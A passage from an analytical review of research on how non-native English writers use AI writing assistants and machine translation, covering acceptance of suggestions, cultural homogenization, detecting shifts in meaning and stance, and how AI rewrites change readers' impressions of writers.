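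People with much less English may ask for a lot of help if they can. *When Scaffolding Breaks* (2025) describes school pupils learning English who wrote in class with a chat assistant. They sent it an average of 59.5 messages per session, though some sent none and one sent 320. In many messages, pupils wrote what they could of a sentence in English, filled in the rest in Korean and asked for a complete English sentence. The mixture of languages differed between high, middle and low performers, but this doesn't show how often they accepted the assistant's suggestions. A pause timer would hardly matter for these pupils because their exposure depends on how often they ask, and the sentences they have half written in Korean already contain their own ideas.

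### Indian and American writers

A more recent experiment, using a much better model, also found higher acceptance outside the English-speaking West. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. GPT-4o gave 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans suggestions of up to ten words, shown in grey after a brief pause, while the rest wrote unaided.

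On average, the Indian participants accepted 25% of the suggestions in a text and the Americans 19%. Reliance, the share of a text's characters that came from the assistant, was 0.53 for the Indians and 0.42 for the Americans.

The researchers report p-values below 0.001 for both differences, but these overstate the certainty. Their test compares every Indian observation with every American one and counts how often the Indian one is higher. For reliance, the count was 10,614. But 36 Indians and 29 Americans make only 1,044 pairs of people, so the test must have treated each person's four texts as separate observations. That gives 144 × 116 = 16,704 pairs of texts, and the Indian writer relied more on the assistant in about 64% of them.

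Someone who likes pressing Tab will probably do so on every topic, so four texts by one person shouldn't count as four independent pieces of evidence. At the extreme, if each person relied on suggestions equally in all four texts, the sample would effectively be 65 people, and a difference of this size would have a p-value of about 0.06. The right p-value is probably between that and the published one. Higher reliance among the Indian participants is still the best reading of the data, but another experiment of this size could easily fail to find it.

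The claim that Indians edited suggestions more is much weaker. They changed or deleted at least one accepted suggestion in 63.5% of texts, against 59.4% for Americans. To test the gap, the researchers repeatedly drew random samples from their own data, 100 for each country, and compared the two sets of percentages as though each sample were a new observation. Almost any gap can become "significant" this way if enough samples are drawn. The samples should instead be used to estimate how uncertain each percentage is. The uncertainty of the difference is about six percentage points, more than the 4.1-point gap. People who accept more suggestions also have more chances to change one.

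Editing may matter less with newer assistants. Buschek and colleagues' participants changed about 21% of the phrases they accepted. In *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), an experiment with email replies on phones, people left 92% of accepted suggestions unchanged. The interfaces differ too much for a strict comparison, but when writers edit so little, a difference in how often they accept suggestions carries over almost unchanged to the text they send.

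Agarwal and colleagues also conclude that Americans gained more from each suggestion. Both groups wrote faster with the assistant, and the time they saved did not differ significantly. The researchers then divided each person's writing speed by the number of suggestions they had accepted, and the Indians scored lower. But writing speed also includes the words people typed themselves. If someone accepts one phrase and types everything else, this measure attributes their whole speed to that phrase, so a group that accepts more suggestions will nearly always score lower.

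Across both countries, participants saw 12,015 suggestions and accepted 1,476, or 12.3%, which is well below the average acceptance rate for either country. The averages are higher because they give every text equal weight, however many suggestions its writer saw. If one writer accepts 5 of 10 suggestions and another accepts 5 of 90, the average of their rates is 28%, but together they accepted only 10%. Texts with many suggestions therefore tended to have low acceptance rates. This is partly because each accepted suggestion can add ten words, which leaves the writer less to type and fewer pauses in which another suggestion can appear. High acceptance can therefore reduce exposure, and a group's total depends on how the two interact.

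### What the extra text changed

The assistant also changed how the Indian participants wrote. The researchers converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and style, then measured how similar the lists were. The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 when people wrote unaided and 0.54 when both groups had the assistant. A simple classifier identified the writer's country correctly for 90.6% of unaided texts and 83.5% of texts written with the assistant. For the leave-request emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have scored about 55% on those emails. Participants did not need to mention local dishes or festivals in them, so the assistant seems to have removed differences of style as well as topic.

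Some of the changes expressed a point of view. An unaided text about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family and lighting earthen lamps. One written with the assistant focused on sweets, gifts and family gatherings, and called the festival a time of "happiness and warmth". Assisted texts about biryani mentioned "rich flavors" and left out regional recipes. These descriptions aren't false, but they present an Indian festival or dish as an outsider might, which fits the definition of an embedded stance.

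There is less evidence that the assistant changed what people chose to write about. Its first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas, but 5 of the 36 Indians with the assistant wrote about Christmas, almost the same proportion as the 3 of 24 without it. Three wrote about sushi with the assistant and none without it. Sixteen of the 36 with the assistant chose an Indian public figure, compared with 13 of the 24 without it, a difference that could easily be chance in groups this small. Like the film reviewers, most participants seem to have kept their own subject and used the assistant's wording to write about it.

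Agarwal and colleagues argue that the influence ran mainly in one direction, because the assistant moved Indian texts towards unaided American writing more than it moved American texts towards unaided Indian writing. They attribute this to the model's Western bias, but greater reliance on the assistant could produce the same pattern. Even if the model's style were equally distant from both groups, the group that took more of its text would move further. The researchers acknowledge that higher reliance may explain the shift, and regard it as part of the finding rather than a flaw. This is reasonable for the question of unequal influence, because the first hypothesis, and part of the second, would predict that one group accepts more text and ends up with more of the assistant's style.

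It is much harder to say that language proficiency was responsible, because the study compared countries and did not test anyone's English. Of the 60 Indian participants, 59 said they spoke English, and 85% had a bachelor's or master's degree. They also differed from the Americans in ways unrelated to English. Agarwal and colleagues cite research in which users outside the West trust AI more, which could raise acceptance even among people with perfect English. But the suggestions fitted the Indian participants' subjects less well, which should have lowered acceptance.

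### Plain and advanced wording

In a cover-letter experiment, non-native English writers did not consistently accept more AI-written text than native writers across plain and elaborate English. For *Bridging or broadening Gaps*, 327 native and non-native English writers in the United States wrote an application for an imaginary job. The researchers then randomly gave them AI-written text with either simple or advanced vocabulary and invited them to revise their letters, using as much of it as they wished. Software measured how much they used.

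Non-native writers favoured the simpler text, while native writers tended to use the advanced version. The difference was larger among people with low writing self-efficacy (little confidence in their writing ability). So whether native or non-native writers accept more suggestions can depend on the vocabulary of the suggested text.

The result also counts against the idea that non-native writers rely more heavily on AI text because it is so much better than their own. In the cover-letter study, participants' judgments of how much better the AI text was did not explain the difference between the groups. Some people interviewed for *Reactive Writers* did treat polished language as a sign of expertise, but people can evidently admire a text without wanting to put their name to it.

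A non-native applicant may prefer plain words because they are unsure whether an unusual word is right, or because they worry about sounding like someone else at the interview. Simple phrases also fit more easily into a letter already in simple English. The experiment did not establish which of these reasons mattered, and skill at judging the text may also have contributed.

The findings are easier to reconcile with the email experiment than they first appear. Buschek and colleagues offered fragments of up to four words, and common suggestions included "please let me know", which almost any learner of English recognises. So non-native writers there were also choosing among short, familiar phrases. In the cover-letter experiment, people could be selective because they were revising and had a finished text to compare with their own, whereas inline suggestions appear mid-sentence. The shopkeeper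 answering the council would probably accept "make the area safer" more readily than "enhance the pedestrian experience", even though both favour the closure. If so, an assistant that adjusts its vocabulary to the writer's level would be more useful to non-native writers, and they would also accept more of its text.

### Scientists outside English-speaking countries

Experiments study writers who already have an assistant switched on. Outside the laboratory, people choose whether to use one, and scientific papers are the largest record of who does. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists…*, examined about two million biomedical papers from 2021 to 2024. They treated each paper as a mixture of human and AI sentences and used its vocabulary to estimate the proportion of each.

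The estimated share of AI sentences rose from 3.8% to 19.3% in papers from non-English-speaking countries and from 5.7% to 17.1% in papers from English-speaking countries. The starting figures predate ChatGPT and are probably mostly error, so the increases are more informative than the levels. The increases were 15.5 and 11.4 percentage points, a difference of about four. After the researchers adjusted for the journal, the field and other features of the papers, the difference was about two points, which is modest compared with the rise in both groups.

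The contrast is sharper between individual countries. Increases were larger where adults have weaker English on average. The rank correlation between a country's score on an international English proficiency index and its increase was −0.65. Between 2021–2022 and 2023–2024, the average share rose by 3.5 points in papers from the Netherlands, which has the highest score, and by 10.2 points in papers from China, which ranks 91st.

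A country's average is a poor guide to the English of the scientist who wrote a paper. Liu and colleagues assigned countries by the authors' institutions, so a British biologist in Shanghai counts as working in China. Among first authors, who usually write the first draft, the increase in English-speaking countries was larger for those with fewer publications and citations and shorter careers. In non-English-speaking countries, those differences almost disappeared, which suggests that established scientists there had adopted the tools nearly as readily as beginners. Difficulty with English would explain that, since seniority does not remove it, but the researchers could not observe who had done the writing.

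Other studies have also found convergence. Science|Business reports on a University of Basel study in which papers from countries where English is not the main language have moved closer to an American benchmark since 2022, especially where the local language is very different from English. The shift was small, at 0.15% in 2023 and 0.4% in 2024, but the researchers found none before 2022. Dalaman, Kalay and Kettlewell (2025) analysed more than a million abstracts and found that native and non-native authors had converged in the variety of words they use. The Indian participants who used GPT-4o converged with Americans in the same way. However, Dalaman and colleagues used the origins of authors' names to infer whether they were native speakers, which would misclassify many people from immigrant families who grew up speaking English.

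None of these figures is an acceptance rate. A rising share of AI sentences could mean that more scientists use an assistant or that each user keeps more of its text. It is also impossible to tell from vocabulary alone whether a scientist used the software to write a paragraph or to polish an existing one. The simplest reading is that people who find English difficult are more likely to seek help with it. Greater use raises a group's total exposure to suggestions even if its members respond to each one just as other writers do.

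## Judging suggested and translated text in a weaker language

Accepting more suggestions does little harm if they match what the writer means. If they don't, usually only the writer could notice, because a council officer reading the shopkeeper's letter doesn't know what the shopkeeper meant to say. Accepting a suggestion is therefore safe only if the writer can tell what it means and implies.

Suppose the shopkeeper types "I don't want street closed because lorry deliver to my shop every morning" and asks an assistant to improve the English. Each of these invented replies has a different fault.

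| Suggested sentence | Problem | What the writer has to notice |
|---|---|---|
| "I am against to close the street because lorries deliver to my shop every morning." | Error | The grammar is wrong, though the meaning survives |
| "I am worried about the street because lorries drive past my shop every morning." | Change of meaning | Deliveries have become passing traffic, which is a reason to close the street |
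| "While I welcome the plan, I would ask the council to bear my morning deliveries in mind." | Change of stance | An objection has become support with a request attached |

A writer who knows some grammar can spot the error. To spot the change of meaning, they must understand the words and compare them with what they intended. The change of stance is harder to see, because the writer has to know what an English reader infers from "While I welcome the plan" and can't look that up in a dictionary. Language models seldom produce phrases like "against to close", so noticing changes of meaning and stance now matters more than noticing errors.

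People who write English poorly may still be able to judge some suggested text. In *How Non-native English Speakers Use, Assess, and Select AI-Generated Paraphrases*, Kim, Le and colleagues (2024) describe people who typed whichever synonym came to mind and then looked through the software's suggestions for the word they wanted.

### How second-language writers assess rewrites

Langsmith (Ito, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) is an editor for non-native researchers who write papers in English. It suggests fluent academic versions of a rough or incomplete sentence. The paper acknowledges that an incomplete draft can have several plausible revisions. All of them may be good English, but only the writer knows which one has the right meaning.

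*Use of an AI-Powered Rewriting Support Software in Context with Other Tools* (2023) examined how non-native English speakers used Langsmith, an AI rewriting tool, to polish academic essays they had drafted. The researchers also interviewed the participants. Most combined Langsmith with other tools, such as machine translation. Those who used machine translation understood and evaluated Langsmith's suggestions differently from those who did not.

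One likely reason is that a person who translates a suggestion into their first language judges both the translation and the English. The translation helps with the meaning but may hide the tone. However, participants chose their own tools, so those who translated may also have had weaker English. *(Dis)placed Contributions* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in video recordings, writers spent a long time scrutinising the software's output and still lacked confidence in their decisions to accept or reject it.

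Kim and colleagues measured how much writers check suggested text. They asked 22 Korean students, who rated their own proficiency between A2 and B2, to write an email with a paraphrasing tool based on GPT-3. For each passage a student selected, the tool offered four rewrites and five optional aids: a quality score, a Korean translation, an explanation of the tone, example sentences and word frequencies. Students opened at least one aid in 193 of 258 cases. Those who rated themselves lower used more aids, averaging 2.4 each time at A2, 1.96 at B1 and 1.17 at B2.

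But students often checked suggestions by deferring to another piece of software. "AI probably has a better understanding of English than I do", one student said. Six used the quality score to choose between sentences they could not tell apart. Ten assumed that the quality of the Korean translation roughly matched that of the English, although translation software can make a good English sentence sound awkward or a bad one sound fluent. In *Design Opportunities for Explainable AI Paraphrasing Tools* (2025), the published version of the study, Kim and colleagues report that translation was the most frequently used aid but did not determine which suggestions students accepted.

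The score could also mislead students. It was higher for rewrites that changed the wording of the selected text but kept its meaning. One student repeatedly accepted a rewrite and asked for another because the score had risen from 78 to 90. From the second round on, the score compared each new rewrite with the previous one, not with the student's own sentence, so small changes of meaning could accumulate while the score improved. About a third of the final sentences went through more than one round.

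Some of the edits that the researchers present as improvements changed the meaning. One student combined two suggestions and changed "I figured out that there was a mistake" to "I discovered that there was a miscalculation", which would be a more specific accusation in an email about a grade. Another student wrote that they "did not apply" for a dormitory, and this became "missed the deadline". Both new versions may have been true. The researchers measured grammar and fluency, and found that errors fell from 0.42 to 0.13 per sentence, but they did not measure whether the sentences kept their meaning.

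### When a native speaker reads the result

A second reader might catch what the writer misses. Xiao and colleagues studied 32 pairs, each with a native English speaker from an American university and a Japanese speaker with limited English. Each pair wrote an advice column for an imaginary magazine, taking turns editing a shared document. The Japanese partner went first in half the pairs.

This order affected how much the Japanese writers contributed. When they went first, they changed the ideas in 13 of 59 pieces of evidence (22%). When they went second, they changed 5 of 72 (7%), and several explained that their partner's draft already seemed finished. The native speakers changed 23% of the pieces when they went first and 33% when they went second. The size of the difference is uncertain, because the analysis treats pieces from the same article as independent and only 16 pairs worked in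 each order.

All the Japanese writers used machine translation, and some also used paraphrasing tools. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the software did not remove the writers' disadvantage. But no group worked without such tools for comparison, so the software may still have reduced it. The interviews provide better evidence of a separate problem, that polished English misled the native speakers about their partners.

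The native speakers had expected to do more of the writing. When they received fluent English, many decided that their partner wrote well but wasn't making much effort. Most did not realise how heavily their partners relied on translation and paraphrasing software, or how long it took to check the output. One Japanese writer spent about five minutes finding an English version of a sentence meaning "I have come to like myself". He kept adjusting the Japanese and comparing the translations, and was still unsure of the result.

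The software also changed the tone of what some people wrote. Two Japanese participants composed gentle advice in Japanese, put it through Google Translate and hoped that their partners would improve the English. One piece of advice came out as "why don't you stop comparing yourself to others", and the other as a statement that the reader might be close to becoming dependent on social networks. The partners, both native speakers, found the sentences accusatory but left them unchanged. One worried about seeming to judge the writer's intention, and the other about seeming to take over.

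Fluent English made the harsh tone look deliberate, whereas clumsy English might have prompted them to ask what their partners meant. A council officer could make the same mistake about a resident's letter, with even less reason to question it. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) raises a similar concern about personal stories, since AI rewriting can change wording and register without leaving clear traces. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* reports that meaning changed even when people asked only for grammar edits, although *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that rewrites remained similar to the originals overall.

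### Fluent translations that are wrong

Machine translation is the extreme case, because the user may be unable to read one of the two texts at all. Someone reading foreign news in translation cannot read the original. A shopkeeper who writes a message in Polish and sends it in English knows what they meant but cannot read what they are sending.

Research on trust in translation has mostly studied readers. Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, showed 89 people in the United States five machine translations of news, each followed by a human translation. Everyone saw the same texts except in the fourth round, when 29 people saw a good translation, 32 saw a clumsy one and 28 saw one that was fluent but misleading.

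After the clumsy translation, average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31. After the misleading one, it fell by only 0.21, which was not significantly different from the control group's change. Trust in the misleading text did not fall even after people saw the correct human translation. It averaged 3.00 before and 3.11 afterwards.

The researchers did not check whether participants noticed that the two versions disagreed, and they used only one example of each kind of bad translation, from systems built in 2016. But the result fits other evidence that people judge translations by how natural they sound. Robertson and Díaz (2022) collected 19 machine-translated conversations in which people role-played situations involving jobs and housing. Later researchers cite their work as evidence that people use fluency as a rule of thumb for overall quality. Martindale, Duh and Carpuat (2021)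 found in *Machine Translation Believability* that believability is closely related to fluency but distinct from it.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowing some of the original language helps people judge a translation. They asked 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington to help a fictional Spanish speaker find a lost item. Visitors saw her Spanish messages with English translations, judged each translation and chose which of two pictures matched the message. Two of the four translations contained errors. In one message, she wrote that she had stepped on letters from many languages, but the translation began "Write letters", which pointed visitors to a wall of handwritten notes instead of a decorated floor.

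The 36 visitors with good Spanish detected every type of error. The 353 with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but not changes of meaning. The 63 with no Spanish did not reliably notice even the clumsy English, which native English speakers had detected when the researchers tested the materials. Only about 21 of these 63 visitors were assigned to each type of error, so the experiment could have missed a modest ability to notice it. The result for people with some Spanish is firmer, and it matters for second-language writers because it shows that people with partial proficiency can notice clumsy wording but miss a change of meaning.

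Visitors who did not know Spanish often relied on a translation without believing it was correct, because they could not assess it and had no other information. A general warning that translations may contain mistakes would not solve this problem, because it would not help them find the mistakes.

Translators can read both texts, but they too have to decide how much of a machine's draft to change. Correcting such a draft instead of translating from scratch is called post-editing. Yamada (2019), in *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, repeated a 2014 experiment with the same source text but used drafts from Google's neural system instead of its older statistical one. The students' mental effort did not differ significantly between the two experiments, but the amount of editing did, and the neural drafts led to better finished translations.

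The number of changes someone makes to a draft is a poor measure of how carefully they checked it, because an editor who changes little may have found little to correct or may have missed the mistakes. The same ambiguity applies to the Korean students, who replaced their own text with an unedited suggestion in 62% of cases. Researchers have to count the remaining mistakes to tell the two explanations apart.

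### What one translated sentence can change

Some changes are hard to see because the two languages express different things in their grammar. Suppose the shopkeeper has a business partner, a woman, who wants the council to close the street at different hours. Having already mentioned her, the shopkeeper writes in Polish:

**Uprzejmie prosi, żeby Państwo rozważyli inne godziny zamknięcia ulicy, bo dostawy mogłyby nie dotrzeć na czas.**

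Suppose a faithful translation would be "She kindly asks you to consider different hours for closing the street, because deliveries might not arrive on time," but the software produces "He wants you to consider different hours for closing the street, because deliveries will not arrive on time."

The partner's gender has changed. The verb *prosi* ("asks") is the same for a man or a woman, and Polish usually omits the pronoun. English needs one here, so the software has to work out the gender from context or guess.

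The request has also lost its politeness. *Uprzejmie prosi* is a courteous way to ask, and *Państwo* is a formal way to address the council. English has only one ordinary word for "you", so the courtesy has to come from the rest of the sentence, but "wants" makes the request sound like a demand.

Finally, *mogłyby* means "might", but the translation has "will". The partner's possible problem is now a prediction that the council can dispute. An English reader would see nothing odd in the sentence, since it is grammatical and still about the same street, hours and deliveries.

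The shopkeeper could check the English by having software translate it back into Polish, a method called back-translation. The result might be *Chce, żeby Państwo rozważyli inne godziny zamknięcia ulicy, bo dostawy nie dotrą na czas*. The shopkeeper can now see that the request has become *chce* ("wants") and that the deliveries' failure to arrive on time is now presented as certain (*nie dotrą*). But the wrong gender is hidden again because the Polish has no pronoun, and the return of the formal *Państwo* makes the letter look more polite than it is in English.

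### Testing back-translation and quality warnings

Doctors who give patients written instructions in another language face the same problem with more at stake. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, cite earlier research in which Google Translate produced potentially harmful errors in 2% of sentences from emergency discharge instructions translated into Spanish and 8% of those translated into Chinese.

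In one experiment, 65 physicians who knew no Chinese saw 28 sentences from real discharge instructions with Google's Chinese translations, and decided whether to give each translation to a patient. They first decided without help. Then 35 saw back-translations into English, and 30 saw labels from quality-estimation software, which predicts how good a translation is without comparing it to a human one.

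The researchers scored each decision by whether it was correct and how confident the physician was, so a confident mistake cost more than a hesitant one. The average score rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with the quality labels, but only from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translation, which was not a significant change. On dangerous errors, however, back-translation worked much better. These are some of the sentences the researchers report:

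| Subject of the sentence | Risk from the translation | Correct decisions with back-translation | Correct decisions with quality labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting epilepsy medication | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons draining a knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drinking enough fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Avoiding certain painkillers | Mild | 31% | 23% |

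The labels help to explain the difference. Of the nine translations that bilingual physicians rated as at least a moderate risk, the software labeled seven as keeping all or most of the meaning. A physician who trusted the label would have approved most of them. Back-translation let physicians see that something was wrong, but those who used it did worse than the label group on good translations. This is a known weakness of the method, because translating the text back can add new errors.

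Back-translation can also reassure people without good reason. Mehandru and colleagues describe an earlier study of hotel bookings in which back-translation greatly increased users' confidence but did not improve the translations.

In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) tested other ways to present the same information. They asked 73 English speakers with little Spanish whether translated COVID-19 advice was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Ten of the 20 translations were safe, and the other ten had problems serious enough to need a bilingual reader. Participants decided first alone and then with one of four aids.

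One aid highlighted suspected errors in the Spanish, and another was a short explanation of the translation's quality, written by Llama 3 70B. Some participants saw a back-translation. The others saw a table of questions about the original text, with answers from both the original and the back-translation. For the shopkeeper's letter, a question might be "Will deliveries arrive on time?", with "might not" as one answer and "will not" as the other.

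With the table, participants made the right decision 76.5% of the time, compared with 71.6% for back-translation, 69.3% for the explanation and 64.7% for the highlights. Guessing would have given about 50%. Every aid except the highlights significantly improved accuracy. The highlights marked words in a language the participants could not read, so even when a warning was correct, they could not tell from it what had changed.

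Participants found the explanation as helpful as the table, but it more often led them to switch from a right answer to a wrong one (13.3% of cases, compared with 7.8% for the table). Comparing two texts in a language they knew was apparently safer than accepting a verdict. Even with the table, though, nearly one in four decisions was wrong. With each aid except the explanation, participants were better at recognising good translations than bad ones.

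### From accuracy to stance

These experiments mostly test whether a translation is accurate, not whether people can recognise its stance. *Improving MT-enabled Triage Performance with Multiple MT Outputs* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2025) is a partial exception. In it, 26 American intelligence analysts with little or no Persian read translated comments from Iranian news sites. They had to identify comments about the war in Ukraine or about Hezbollah and ISIS, and then decide whether each was positive or negative about its subject.

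The 12 analysts who normally saw only one neural translation named the subject correctly nearly 80% of the time when they relied on it alone, but judged the attitude correctly only 70.5% of the time. Their accuracy on attitude differed by just 4.8 percentage points between the good translations and the potentially misleading ones, so they misjudged the attitude in at least about a quarter of the comments with good translations. Attitude was evidently hard to recognise even in a good translation, perhaps because the comments were short, informal and lacking in context.

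Most of these experiments used older systems. The translations in the analysts' study predate large language models, and Ki and colleagues used artificial errors. The error rates are therefore a poor guide to the assistants of late 2026. The findings about people's judgement should stay relevant for longer, because better software produces clumsy wording less often, which leaves users with fewer clues that a sentence is wrong.

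Some of this applies to writing assistants too. A second-language writer may treat fluency as a sign of quality, just as some users of slanted assistants took polished prose as a sign of expertise. A comparison in the writer's first language should help them judge the text more than a score or a warning in English would.

But unlike a translation, an inline suggestion has no original to check it against. If the assistant proposes that closing the street would "make the area safer and more welcoming for families", the shopkeeper can learn from a perfect Polish translation what the words mean, but not that the assistant could equally well have proposed a sentence about lost trade. The participants in the social media experiment were adults in the United States writing in English, and most still failed to notice the assistant's slant, so good English alone is probably not enough to detect one.

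None of these studies compares how well people at different levels of proficiency detect a slant in suggested text. A direct test could show pairs of fluent, accurate sentences that differ only in stance to Polish speakers with A2, B1 and C1 English, and ask which sentence in each pair favours the closure. Some pairs would be in English and others in Polish. If the A2 group did much worse than the C1 group in English but equally well in Polish, their difficulty would be with English rather than with recognising an opinion.

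## What happens when the assistant rewrites a weak draft

A writer who uses a rewriting tool makes one decision about the whole text instead of many small ones. For example, a shopkeeper who pastes an eighty-word letter into an assistant and asks it to improve the English gets the entire letter back rewritten and decides whether to send it.

Writers can check a rewrite against their own draft, whereas an inline suggestion has no original to compare it with. But the software may merge or reorder sentences, so the two versions no longer match line by line. It may also leave words out. If the draft said that the closure would "perhaps" delay deliveries and the rewrite omits "perhaps", nothing on the screen looks wrong. A second-language writer has to make this comparison in the language they needed help with.

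### How readers see the writer

*Measuring and mitigating persona distortions from AI writing assistance* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) contains the fullest results from the British experiment described earlier, in which 1,501 people edited AI paragraphs about politics. The researchers ran it in June and July 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and ChatGPT-4o. Each participant also wrote their own paragraph of at least 100 words on each of three propositions.

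Participants left most of the AI paragraphs unedited, then chose which version they would use to explain their opinion to someone. They preferred the AI paragraph in 63% of cases and their own in about 16%, and had no preference in the rest. They had already written their own version, so convenience can't explain this. In about a third of all cases, they preferred the AI paragraph and said that it reflected their opinion better than their own did.

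The researchers showed both versions to 10,017 other British adults without mentioning AI. On 100-point scales, the AI versions made writers seem 7.4 points more confident and 4.3 points more extreme in their opinions. Readers also found the AI versions 22.7 points more informative, 9 points clearer, and slightly less angry.

With the AI version, the odds that readers took the writer for a native English speaker rose 4.1-fold. If half of readers would have thought so from the unaided text, about 80% would from the AI version. The odds of seeming more educated rose 5.3-fold.

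Many second-language writers would be glad of this, and some may use an assistant for that reason. But Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions with what the writers reported about themselves, and found that AI had made the impressions less accurate. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants' acceptance of AI averaged 81 for making their writing clearer, but only 35 for making their political position seem more extreme. They still approved paragraphs with both effects, and warning another group of writers about the effects did not change how often that group edited.

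The altered impressions also affected readers' behaviour. In a follow-up experiment, 802 readers received 20p for each of four paragraphs and chose how much to give the author. They believed the amount would triple and the author would decide how much to return, so giving money was a sign of trust. Readers trusted AI-assisted writers substantially more. In another follow-up, 7,996 people reported their views before and after reading paragraphs by others. AI-assisted text was more persuasive when it had changed readers' impressions of the writer more. A better-sounding letter could therefore help a second-language writer be taken seriously, even when it argues for something slightly different from what they meant.

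### Whether weaker drafts change more

The most important result for second-language writers is that AI may have a larger effect on weaker drafts. It raised perceived confidence by 18.3 points for paragraphs at the 10th percentile, which sounded hesitant, but by only 2.6 points for those at the 90th, which already sounded sure.

If the percentiles rank people's own paragraphs by readers' scores, part of this gap is regression to the mean. A paragraph can get a low score because it is hesitant or because it happened to get strict readers. Even if nobody changed a word, new readers would tend to score the lowest-scoring paragraphs higher and the highest-scoring ones lower.

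Each paragraph had about ten readers, which limits the effect of luck on its score. Perceived confidence in people's own paragraphs had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 24.1 points. Suppose that figure describes individual ratings, and that half of the variance comes from real differences between paragraphs and half from disagreement between readers. New readers would then score a paragraph at the 10th percentile about 2 points higher and one at the 90th about 2 points lower, so luck would explain about 4 points of the 15.7-point gap. If only a quarter of the variance came from real differences, luck would explain about 8 points, or half.

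A second check compares all the ratings with and without AI. With AI, average perceived confidence rose by 7.4 points and the standard deviation fell from 24.1 to 20.5. If both sets of ratings followed bell curves, the 10th percentile would rise by about 12 points and the 90th by about 3. Regression to the mean cannot cause this narrowing, because the check doesn't select low scorers. A ceiling effect might cause some of it, since a paragraph that already scores 90 has little room to improve.

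The follow-up experiments suggest that some texts really did change more than others. Röttger and colleagues used the first readers' ratings to select the pairs of paragraphs with the largest and smallest overall changes in impression, then showed them to new readers. The larger changes made AI text more persuasive to the new readers, which should not have happened if the differences between pairs had been only luck.

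Hesitant paragraphs therefore probably gain more, though how much more is uncertain. However, a hesitant paragraph isn't necessarily in poor English. One resident may write "I am not sure this is good idea" because they have doubts about the closure, and another because they don't know how to object more strongly in English. A confident rewrite misrepresents the first resident but may convey the second's view more accurately. The main results don't separate writers by first language or education, so they can't show which case is more common among second-language writers.

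The evidence is firmer on the effect of how much text a person gives the assistant, which the researchers assigned at random. Across 20 of the readers' ratings, the average size of the change was 10.2 points when the model received only a number for the writer's position and 9.8 when it received a list of reasons. When it received a full paragraph, the average was 5.9 points if it was told to "improve" the paragraph and 4.5 if it was told to "rewrite" it.

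Supplying a full draft roughly halved the distortion. This may disadvantage people who find writing hard, because a fluent writer can paste in a finished letter, while someone with less English may manage only three short notes and leave the assistant to supply the rest. The second person's letter would probably differ more from what they would have written themselves, even if both people checked the result equally well.

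The percentile figures come from the main analysis, which pools all three kinds of input, and in two thirds of cases the model never saw the person's paragraph. Much of the apparent improvement in weak drafts may therefore come from replacing them with new text. To measure the effect of rewriting itself, the researchers would need to compare weak and strong drafts only where the model received them, which should be possible with their public data.

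### What a request for better grammar changes

Asking only for grammar corrections should leave the assistant less room to change the content. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* reports that models changed the meaning even with this instruction, but the details of the experiment weaken that conclusion.

The researchers used essays about self-driving cars that 86 university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each draft, and the student had revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, then used software to measure how far each version's meaning had moved from the draft. The students' revisions changed the meaning of their essays slightly, in various directions. When asked for a general revision, the models changed the meaning more, and mostly in the same direction.

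In the grammar test, the models were told to revise the essay for grammar. But in the main version, they also received the expert's comments on claims, evidence and reasoning, so a model that changed an argument may just have been following those comments.

Without the comments, the shift in meaning was about a third as large. On one of the two measures, it fell from 0.033 to 0.012 for Gemini and from 0.042 to 0.013 for GPT-5 mini. These figures have no everyday unit, but the drop suggests that most of the change came from the comments rather than the request for better grammar. The test of "minimal" edits is weaker still, because the models were told to rewrite the essay at a similar length, not to change as little as possible.

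A small average shift can still include serious mistakes. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". In a grammar edit, Claude 3.5 Haiku dropped "perhaps" and changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The conclusion stayed the same, but the new reason contradicted it. A fluent reader might notice the contradiction, but a second-language writer who checks that the main words are still there might not, because the sentence still contains drawbacks, benefits and the negative.

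*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026) reports that AI rewrites kept the core meaning, with 87% of similarity scores above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. This seems to contradict the findings above, but such scores depend heavily on a text's subject and vocabulary. A rewrite that reversed one reason in an essay about self-driving cars would probably still score very high, even though the change could matter to the writer.

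### Firmer opinions in one study, neutral essays in another

In the British experiment, readers judged AI-assisted writers to be more extreme, but *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* found that people who relied heavily on AI wrote more neutral essays. In this separate experiment, 100 native English speakers in the United States answered the question "Does money lead to happiness?" The researchers let 55 of them, chosen at random, use GPT-4o mini.

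Of these 55 people, 28 wrote most of the text themselves, including 12 who generated none of it with the model. The other 27 used the model extensively, and the share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among them than among people who wrote without AI. This increase is relative, so if 30% of the unaided essays had been neutral, the figure for heavy users would be about 51%.

The researchers take this as evidence that the essays failed to convey people's real opinions, but participants chose how much to use the model. Someone with no firm view about money and happiness has more reason to let the model write the essay, and a neutral essay would then accurately reflect their opinion. The questionnaire before the task covered AI and writing habits, not the essay question, so it can't rule this out. Comparing all 55 people who had the assistant with all 45 who did not would have preserved the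 benefit of random assignment.

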